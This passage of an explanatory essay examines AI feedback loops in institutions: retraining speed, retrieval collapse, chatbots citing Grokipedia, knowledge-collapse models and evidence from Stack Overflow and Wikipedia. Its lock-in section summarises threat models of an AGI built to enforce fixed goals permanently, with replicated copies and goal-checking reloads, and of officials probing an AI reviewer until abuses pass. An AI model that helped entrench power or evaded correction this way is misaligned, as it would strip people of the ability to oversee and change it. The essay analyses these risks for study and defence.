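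| Reliance on the AI | No AI | Fast retraining (κ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (κ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 20% | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| Majority 1%, minority 90% | 88% | 92% | 78% |

With slow retraining, the AI brings the consensus close to the fair 75%, whether both groups rely on it equally or mainly the minority does. With fast retraining, it helps in the first case but does harm in the second. An AI that is retrained quickly copies current beliefs, which the majority's internal conversations have already distorted, and the minority then adopts those distorted beliefs in place of its own evidence. An AI that is retrained slowly stays close to its first output, which it formed from the original signals.

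Designers rarely know in advance who will rely on a system or how segregated its users are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that would improve on having no AI across a range of such conditions. They proved that a range of weights works only if the system updates more slowly than a critical speed. Above that speed, the set of weights that work under all the conditions has measure zero, which leaves the designer no margin for error. The proof assumes considerable segregation. When the majority is three times the size of the minority, the proof requires a range of conditions that starts above a sixfold preference for contact within one's own group and extends beyond a sixtyfold preference, although the paper describes these bounds as sufficient, not necessary.

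Slow retraining does well in this model because all the evidence arrives at the start and nothing changes afterwards. In a welfare office where claimants' circumstances change, an AI that stays close to its first output goes out of date, so the result doesn't mean that institutions should simply retrain less often. The AI protects the group by continuing to use evidence from before people had heard its answers. An office can achieve this at any retraining speed if it keeps such evidence separate, for instance by having investigators decide some cases without seeing the score.

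### Local aggregators and a global one

The same paper compares one global AI with several local ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. A local aggregator trains only on the beliefs of the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local newspapers and professional bodies have acted as local aggregators, and specialised AI models could too.

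Under these conditions, local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for every topic, so giving more weight to the group that knows about local hospitals means giving less to the group that knows about local industry. When each topic has its own feedback loop, errors on one topic also don't spread to the other.

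Part of this advantage is assumed, because the model gives each local aggregator the right experts from the start. A real community can be confidently wrong about its own affairs. A large language model can also weight sources differently by topic, learning to follow cardiologists on hearts and farmers on soil. The theorem applies best to systems that treat all contributors alike, such as a national fraud model that applies big-city patterns to villages. Whether several models actually behave independently is a separate question.

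### Retrieval closes the loop without retraining

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and base their answers on the pages they find, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). If someone publishes an AI answer, it can influence later answers as soon as the search tool finds it, without anyone retraining the model.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this at the firm Graphite with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that have since been superseded. They took 1,019 questions, such as which Twitch streamers are the best, and started with pages that commercial AI systems had cited. In each round, a model answered the question ten times and expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which the researchers added to the available sources for the next round.

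They counted a question about people, products or places as collapsed once all ten answers named exactly the same ones. They counted any other question as collapsed once the two answers in every pair they sampled were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. Without the model's own articles, collapse did not occur.

Replacing one article could be enough to make a question collapse. In the version that replaced a single source per round, the share of questions about named things that had collapsed rose from 3% at the start to 23% after the first replacement. Replacing every source at once brought it only slightly higher, to 29%. In the most realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, about three-quarters of questions still collapsed in the main comparison.

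The models gave their own articles far more influence than their number warranted:

| Type of source | Share cited in an answer |
|---|---|
| Original page, written by people | 7.4% |
| Original page, written by AI | 9.4% |
| Article the model wrote from its own answer | 38.9% |

Quality explains only part of the gap. Among sources that all received top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own articles 38% of the time and the other articles 13% of the time. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models favoured the content of their own articles or the style.

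The outcome also depended on chance. Nine runs of the question about streamers each ended with different names. In one run, a streamer who appeared in half of the first answers was in every answer by the end, while another who was common at first disappeared. Someone who asked the question twice at that point would get the same list both times and might take it for a consensus.

Collapse is probably slower in practice than in the simulations, because they added no new human writing. Most of the questions also had no single right answer, whereas identical answers to a factual question may be correct. The experiment also doesn't show that AI text in general causes collapse. A detection tool classified about 40% of the original pages for the questions about named things as AI-written, yet hardly any of those questions had collapsed at the start.

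An office's own archive may be at more risk than the web. If caseworkers use an AI assistant to draft memos and save them in the folders it searches, the assistant will soon be retrieving its own drafts. Druck and Smith did not test this, but their result is a reason to check for it. The office can ask the assistant the same question ten times, first with its drafts in the search and then without them, and compare the answers. It can also label drafts when staff save them and keep them out of the search. Excluding AI text is much less reliable on the open web, because detection tools miss some of it and one missed page can be enough to affect an answer.

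### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

The best-documented case of chatbots using another AI's text as a source involves Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. The chatbot Grok writes and edits its entries, many of which it initially copied or adapted from Wikipedia. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, it cited Grokipedia nine times, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia in answers about petroleum production and Scottish ales.

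In one answer, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia while repeating a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in the trial involving David Irving. It did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian prompted it to repeat well-known falsehoods, such as those about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The citations appeared on more obscure subjects, where readers are less likely to notice a mistake and have fewer other pages to compare. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and shows which ones it used.

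Estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia differ widely. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that the analytics firm Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%, and Wikipedia in about 21%. Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at only 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations, but that could explain the gap only if a typical answer had about a hundred citations, so the two firms' samples must also differ. Ahrefs found far fewer answers citing Grokipedia from other chatbots, with about 8,600 from Gemini and two from Perplexity.

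Mistakes in such a source last longer if nobody can correct them. Readers of Grokipedia cannot edit entries, but they can suggest changes, which Grok is supposed to review. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that this process had halted. According to ThePrint, it had settled most suggestions within minutes until about 24 April, but had approved or rejected none since. Requests to add SpaceX's undisputed stock market launch of 12 June were still waiting, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. Two of xAI's automated accounts, which had made 57.8% of all edit requests, had also stopped submitting them. The suggestion form stayed online, so visitors could easily have believed that corrections were still possible.

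Grokipedia can still be useful. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits it with showing that AI is good at finding facts in obscure parts of the internet. But if a chatbot cites the Grokipedia entry instead of the page where Grok found the fact, it doesn't show readers the original evidence.

These reports document Grok's text entering other companies' answers, but nobody has traced a claim from those answers back into the text Grok draws on. A reader can be misled even if that never happens. If she checks ChatGPT's answer against the page it cites, and that page is an AI-written entry that ChatGPT paraphrased, the agreement between them is not evidence that the claim is true. She has to follow the citations back to something that does not rest on an AI answer, such as a court record, a measurement or a witness. If several pages lead to the same record,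 they count as one piece of evidence.

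## How reliance on AI can reduce the supply of new knowledge

Readers can trace an answer to a record, a measurement or a witness only if people keep producing such evidence. Suppose a programmer runs into an error that no manual explains. In 2021 she might have asked about it on a public forum, where the reply would have helped everyone who ran into the same error later. Now she asks a chatbot in private and fixes her program. This works just as well for her, but the next person who searches for the error finds no public record of it.

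*Knowledge collapse* is a lasting narrowing or loss of what a community knows, as people rely on AI and contribute less themselves. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses the term mainly for narrowing. Language models tend to give answers near the centre of what they have learned, so people who rely on them come across fewer unusual ideas. In Peterson's simulation, people chose between traditional methods and a cheaper AI-assisted one. Public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount on AI content than with no discount.

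*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how reliance on AI can reduce the supply of new knowledge when people stop doing the work that used to produce it.

### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge*, such as an understanding of how a disease works, is useful to everyone. *Context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

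A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also learns something about the disease that her colleagues can use. She makes the effort for the patient's sake. Her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to make the effort worthwhile for her, so she ignores its benefit to others, which economists call an *externality*. If an AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and her colleagues lose what she would have learned about the disease.

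This model, like that of Qiu and colleagues, works with precision. If X is the community's general knowledge, e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is what a unit of effort adds to the pool, then

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e) + Σ².

Σ² stands for change in the world, such as new diseases, which makes some old knowledge obsolete in every period. Leaving out constants, each person chooses her effort so that

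e^(1/ε) = G(X)·g(Y).

G(X) is her chance of being right about the general question. Y is her precision about her own case, and g(Y) is how much one more unit of that precision would improve her chance of being right about her case. General knowledge encourages effort because it raises G(X), while AI advice discourages effort because it adds to Y, and each further unit of Y helps less. The *elasticity* ε measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. If the reward falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%.

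If ε is below 4, general knowledge settles at a single positive level, which falls as AI advice improves. If ε is above 4, there can be two stable levels, a high one and zero, with a tipping point between them. Below the tipping point, people know too little for effort to be worthwhile, so they make less effort and know even less in the next period. More accurate AI advice lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet. If the advice becomes more accurate than that, general knowledge falls to zero whatever its starting level.

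### What collapse would look like

The figures below come from these equations with invented values: ε = 5, Σ² = 0.25, λ·I = 1,000,000, and a precision of 1 for what people know about their own case without effort or AI. A decision succeeds only if the person is right about both questions.

| Precision of AI advice | Right about own case | Right about general question | Right about both | Tipping point for general knowledge |
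|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 95% | 65% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 95% | 74% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 91% | 77% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 61% | 54% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 89% | 0% | 0% | collapse from any level |

In the long run, the best precision is about 0.9, and collapse becomes inevitable just above 1.5. But if a community that had no AI advice starts receiving it with a precision of 1.6, the share of people who are right about both questions at first rises from 65% to 85%. It does not fall below 65% until the sixth period, so anyone who evaluated the AI early would conclude that it had helped.

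### The proposal to make AI less accurate

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy from the model. A regulator first suspends AI advice until people have rebuilt general knowledge, then permanently adds random noise to the advice to cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. If general knowledge is still high, the regulator can skip the first phase.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no developer has a reason to degrade its own product, and that a country leading in AI would have little interest in a treaty requiring this. The cap would also leave little room for error. When a very large community pools its knowledge, the best precision in the model is ε/(1 + ε) of the collapse threshold. The trap exists only if ε is above 4, which puts the best precision at more than 80% of the threshold. Setting the cap 25% too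 high would therefore cause a collapse.

In the model, a much safer remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which always increases welfare and raises the collapse threshold. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

### Questions programmers no longer ask in public

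Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, has dated questions from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site's weekly posts with those on four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, and ChatGPT was weak at mathematics at the time.

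Over the next six months, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower relative to the other sites, and the gap reached 25% by the end. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, but they fell by about 20,000 in those six months. Beginners and experts alike posted less, and posts received about as many votes as before, so ChatGPT had not replaced only the worst posts.

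*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until November 2025. By then, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below what the earlier trend predicted. The study had no comparison sites, so other causes may account for part of the decline. Among questions about Python, the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the basic share fell from about a third to under 7%.

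Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. But the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises, if the total shrinks enough. If Python questions also fell by 80%, people asked only 20 for every 100 the old trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with 15 of every 100 before. Losing the easy questions may do little harm because many of the old answers are still online, but advanced questions are more likely to concern something new.

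### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of popular articles and measured how closely they matched the originals. They analysed the 2,206 newest of these articles. After ChatGPT's release, readership of the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well fell relative to the rest. These articles also had fewer edits, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap opened mainly because activity on the other articles rose, while activity on the ones GPT-3.5 could imitate well hardly changed.

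Acemoglu and Ozdaglar were also on that team. Their paper on knowledge collapse cites the study as evidence that people both read Wikipedia less and write less for it, but the study's result on edits isn't enough to support the claim about writing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared twelve language editions, six of them in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available. Readership grew somewhat less in those six, but there was little sign of any effect on edits or the number of editors.

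Both studies cover an early period, and Wikipedia readership has since declined. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic post on usage trends, reports about 8% fewer human page views over several months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. In November, the foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirmed the decline but called its exact size uncertain, because the foundation has changed how it identifies bots. AI search summaries probably explain only part of the decline. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the metric.

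The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active editors is still falling too, and that new registrations have dropped steeply, although activity has grown on the Foundation's image collection and database. These figures have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of social media, where many younger people now look for information.

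### More papers on fewer topics

In the natural sciences, AI use is associated with higher output. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

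To compare the range of topics, the team represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured the diameter of samples of papers. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that researchers were focusing on the same popular result without building on each other's work. The range of topics seems to have narrowed because AI is easiest to use where data is plentiful.

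AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the 4.63% narrowing does not apply to science as a whole. Most of the data predates chatbots, and Hao and colleagues could not fully establish that AI caused the differences. Still, their results suggest that a field can produce more knowledge every year while neglecting questions for which little data exists, a harm that the collapse model leaves out.

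### Where the missing effort may have gone

Kallel and El Louadi point out that people who stop posting in public may still be reasoning in private chats or company wikis. Jiang (2026) tested something close to this in *Coding Alone?*, which followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between 2019 and 2025. Before mid-2022, programmers who produced more code than usual in a quarter also tended to review and discuss more of other people's work. Afterwards, that link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the weakening coincided with when each had adopted AI.

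This is consistent with people moving to private problem-solving, although a weaker link does not prove that public discussion fell. Anyone who needs the public record loses it in either case. The move can also deepen lock-in to a particular AI company. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. That company can learn from them, while its rivals lose the public data they would need to catch up.

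People might also use the time AI saves them to solve harder problems and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi say that the central mechanism would fail if this happened systematically. The estimated drop in advanced Python questions on Stack Overflow is evidence against this happening there, but people may be publishing elsewhere.

Whether a trap is possible depends on ε, which nobody has measured. It probably varies between fields. Doctors and lawyers have to keep learning because of licensing and liability, whereas a hobby programmer can stop whenever a chatbot does the job. A single national estimate would therefore be of little use to a hospital or a welfare office.

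Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and makes decisions for only one period. Real generations overlap, and some older experts spend their time preserving knowledge and passing it on, much as grandmothers do in anthropologists' accounts of human evolution. These experts aren't motivated by the private reward that AI advice reduces. Robbins is right that even a small, steady contribution from them would keep general knowledge above zero. However, general knowledge might stay only slightly above zero, and today's experts learned as novices by doing the work that AI now does.

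### When AI produces the knowledge itself

AI already adds to general knowledge in some fields, contrary to the basic model's assumption that it adds nothing. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. They also argue that AI can make human effort more useful to others, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

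Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI-made knowledge, which they call *synthetic data*. In this version, AI adds a fixed amount of precision to the common pool in every period, whatever people do. General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, and it settles at a higher level the more AI contributes. More accurate personal advice still lowers that level. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main insights hold as long as synthetic data is not a perfect substitute for human effort.

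Total collapse is the least robust of the model's predictions, because even a small contribution to general knowledge from AI can prevent it, though the direction of the effects still holds. In the worked example, people added about 650 units of precision per period before AI arrived. When the accuracy of AI advice is 1.6, general knowledge would otherwise vanish, but adding 0.5 units per period from AI keeps 78% of people right about the general question. About 70% are then right about both questions, which is better than the 65% without AI but worse than the 77% that less accurate advice could achieve.

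Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In a welfare office, no machine can check whether an unusual pattern of payments is innocent, so someone has to phone the employer and write down what they learn.

### Rogers' paradox and who pays for learning

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying others can spread through a population without making it better off, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so copiers do better than learners while most people still learn for themselves. As more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than learners, and by then the average person is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

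Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies the paradox to AI. Facts change with probability u between one AI release and the next. Learners find out the truth at cost c and are always right. Askers consult the AI for free and are right with probability a. What both groups write becomes training data. People switch to whichever option pays better until

a = 1 − c.

If finding out costs 0.3, the AI ends up 70% accurate, however good its design. When copying is perfect and people write all the training text, the share who must keep learning is

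u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)),

or about 12% if 5% of facts change between releases. If the AI writes 30% of the text directly, the share rises to about 18%.

The result that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When Le spread these costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, average welfare rose from 0.70 to 0.84, and the people with the highest costs gained most. The paradox also disappears if askers can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and investigate only when it is wrong. Average welfare then reaches about 0.93 and stays there.

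Le's model and the collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues differ on what happens as knowledge declines. In Le's model, the AI gets worse, so learning becomes worthwhile again and the decline stops. In the collapse model, the AI's advice stays accurate however little people know, while the loss of general knowledge makes learning less worthwhile. Le's assumption seems more plausible, because an AI that depends on human knowledge should get worse as that knowledge disappears. But the decline stops only if people notice that the AI's answers have become less reliable, and Le has not tested whether real users do.

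### Signs that an institution's supply is shrinking

A welfare office can watch for this in its own shared guidance and case notes. Kallel and El Louadi suggest measures of public contribution that an office could adapt:

- **Contributors.** Count how many staff add something to the shared guidance each quarter and how many have stopped altogether. Kallel and El Louadi expect people who stop to matter more than people who write a little less.
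- **New problems.** Count the kinds of case that staff have documented for the first time. The total number of entries can stay the same while the range of subjects shrinks.
- **Original evidence.** Check what share of new entries rests on an interview, a document or a visit, and what share only repeats an AI answer.
- **Private questions.** Track how many questions staff put to the AI assistant and how many to colleagues. If the questions have only moved, the office may be able to recover what staff learned by publishing the useful answers once someone has checked them.

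Outdated answers are a later warning sign. Le trained a series of small language models on invented facts about where people lived, 40% of which changed between generations. When humans had written only 30% of the training text and each model built on the previous one, the models gave an old address for 21% of the people. With entirely new human text, the figure was at most 3%. The office can run a similar test by asking its assistant about rules that changed in the past year.

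Staff cuts or a heavier caseload could also reduce contributions. If the office gives the assistant to some teams several months before others, it can compare the teams' contributions over the same period. It should start counting contributions before the first team gets access, because decisions may improve for years while contributions fall.

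## How long such lock-in could last

Michigan took nine years to undo its automated fraud findings. The Dutch Council of State dropped the all-or-nothing rule two years after the National Ombudsman had criticised it. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect advanced AI to make certain kinds of lock-in last for centuries or longer, while others think AI will make bad judgments easier to get rid of.

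A rough way to estimate how long a lock-in will last is to list the events that could end it, such as a contract renewal, a court ruling, an election or a better model, and guess the chance that one of them will end it in a given year. If that chance stays at 10%, the lock-in lasts ten years on average. At 1%, it lasts a century on average but has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Even a small chance of correction rules out permanence if it stays steady, so anyone who predicts indefinite lock-in has to explain why that chance would keep falling towards zero.

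### Fixed goals that an AI enforces

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offer such an explanation in *AGI and Lock-in*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They call a feature of society locked in after a moment that removes most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. The philosopher William MacAskill recounts and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

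Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. In MacAskill's summary, it would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
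4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer versions still have the same goal.

The fourth step removes a source of change that human institutions have always had. When judges retire, their successors read the same text differently. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

MacAskill argues that a political order could last even though none ever has. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles, and says the forces behind past change could stop one by one. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. Invention would stop upsetting the social order once people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Foreign rivals would matter less if one power dominated, or if defence became much easier than attack.

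Rulers would not need all of this at the start. If they were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether they keep power permanently depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10% at every stage, they have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but they will lose power eventually. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

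Some of the premises already hold today. People in power often try to stay there, and any office can store an exact copy of a model and consult it decades later. But no AI system in the cases described so far could force people to keep using it. Michigan's fraud software, for example, could not resist the courts and legislators who intervened. Two countries that wanted an AI to enforce a treaty would also need to verify each other's systems, which MacAskill says would require further advances in understanding what goes on inside a model. MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to deserve work now.

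### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that permanent lock-in can happen without anyone wanting it. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people's needs entirely.

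If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get most of their money from oil or similar sources. Because they depend less on taxpayers, they have less need to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could also replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order with AI.

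The systems could then fail to correct each other. If people lose their jobs to AI and the state supports them with payments, they keep their income but now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can meanwhile spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that favour AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible.

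Current cases support the claim about incentives. New York's labour department advertises the savings from its fraud detector, and the United Arab Emirates will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt AI agents. The premise that states will no longer need people is still a forecast. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, about 60% of US national income still goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century.

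The Dutch childcare scandal is mixed evidence that human participation protects against lock-in. People kept the harsh rule in force for years, so their participation is a weaker safeguard than the argument implies. But people inside the state also objected to the rule and eventually dropped it. If AI systems had done all their jobs, the families would have needed some other way to make the state respond.

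Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose work or status organise, as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded rules on AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

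Resistance doesn't always succeed, though. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help states stop unrest before it spreads. Strikes have to come early, because they work only while employers need the strikers. Differences between countries are a stronger objection to the theory, because a country that kept people involved could show the others how to bring them back. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition will eliminate such countries. If countries that kept people in charge of important decisions prospered for decades alongside more automated rivals, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

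### Procedures that pass to the next government

Elections can end a bad policy, but a new government inherits its predecessor's AI procedures. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models the possible consequences. Before an agency can use AI in decisions that must stand up in court, it has to add thresholds, records and rules for exceptions. These determine which official actions pass review and which the system flags. Peterson calls the boundary between them the *alignment surface*.

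In an ordinary bureaucracy, a minister who wants to target political opponents has to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and any of them might leak the plan. If an AI system reviews submissions instead, the minister's staff can revise one until it passes. Peterson finds that once review deters blatant abuse, making procedures more auditable and standardised can increase the danger, because a dishonest successor can more easily learn what will pass. Well-intentioned governments may also find it hard to scale back a system after a temporary push for efficiency.

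Peterson offers a formal model but no case study. New York's fraud detector, an emergency tool that became permanent, fits the point about scaling back. The practical lesson is to restrict and log repeated test submissions, including those by senior officials. An agency will miss this risk if it judges its safeguards only by how well they catch current violations.

### Why many lock-ins may be short

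AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations from a chatbot site, which changed model versions at least three times in that period. Each replacement is a chance to drop an error, and an institution that tests a new model against the old one will see where their answers differ.

Replacing an AI system, however, can leave old verdicts and criteria in place, as in the case of the woman whose back pay looked like fraud. Jedlička makes a similar point about *foundational imprints*, which are early choices about training data and rules of behaviour that developers may pass on to later models.

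Competition also helps to correct errors, because a company can win customers by fixing what a rival gets wrong. But Kulveit and colleagues expect it to put firms that keep slow human oversight at a disadvantage. Competition corrects the mistakes that buyers notice and are harmed by, which may be enough for a programmer whose code fails to run. A welfare office that buys a fraud model isn't harmed by its false accusations, so its vendors have little reason to compete on avoiding them.

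The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case on how slowly AI is adopted. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that a long series of steps separates the two. Organisations and lawmakers can change course at each step. Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories in the newsletter's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners at first simply replaced their steam engines with electric power, with disappointing results, and needed 40 years to work out how to reorganise their factories around electricity.

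Narayanan's team also found that AI agents had become far more capable over about two years but only 5 to 10 percentage points more reliable. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may handle the same 70% every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. An office could safely delegate work only to the first kind. Narayanan concludes that, for now, a general-purpose agent in a high-stakes job needs a person working with it.

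Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems before they depend on a system. The UAE's two-year target will test whether a government can move much faster. Slowness can also prolong a lock-in, because an institution that takes decades to adopt AI could take as long to abandon it. Air traffic control, an example Narayanan and Kapoor use, still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They oppose treating any of this as inevitable.

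AI may also reduce the work of rechecking old decisions. An office with 40,000 past fraud findings, for example, would need 80,000 caseworker hours to review them all at two hours each. If a model read every file and picked out the 5% most likely to be wrong, caseworkers could review those in 4,000 hours. Claimants benefit too, because AI makes it easier to file a lawsuit, as Narayanan notes. But a model trained on the old decisions will tend to reproduce them, and no model can recheck a decision if the file contains only the first system's output.

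### Proofs that need no one's agreement

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its average pattern. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

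This check didn't depend on what anyone believed or on who produced the proof. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had not expected a proof before 2050. The proof also came from a company with an interest in the result. In the feedback loops described earlier, an AI answer gains authority because people repeat it, but repeating a false proof would not make Lean accept it.

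Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the case doesn't show AI overturning a mistaken consensus. But a valid disproof would have passed the same check, so the proof gained no advantage from agreeing with the experts.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem. A government that turned a benefits regulation into code would face the same difficulty. Software might prove that the code applies the written rule exactly, but it could not prove that the rule captures what legislators meant or treats claimants fairly.

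A result can also be certain before anyone understands it. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof. That began to change quickly because the code was public. People cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and some leading mathematicians have started to understand it. They could do this without Anthropic's permission, whereas someone who wants to examine a commercial fraud model usually needs permission from the vendor.

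### Fields without a proof-checker

People disagree about how far this success extends. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". *Understanding AI* says the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, many judgments institutions make have no definite test.

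In the natural sciences, experiments provide an independent check, though they take time. A laboratory can test whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, no matter how many articles say it does. Economic forecasts are harder to check because people react to them. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* gives the example of a central bank that warns of persistent inflation. Bond yields may rise and credit may tighten before the bank changes its interest rate, so the warning alters the outcome people would use to judge it.

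A fraud finding combines several kinds of question. The employer's payroll records can show whether a deposit was back pay. The office must infer from incomplete evidence whether the claimant meant to deceive it. How many innocent people an office may investigate to catch one cheat is a question of values, which a more capable model cannot settle by proof. An office that wants to benefit from AI's progress should therefore separate the factual parts of a judgment from the rest, and record what evidence would show each factual part to be wrong.

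### Which judgments to protect first

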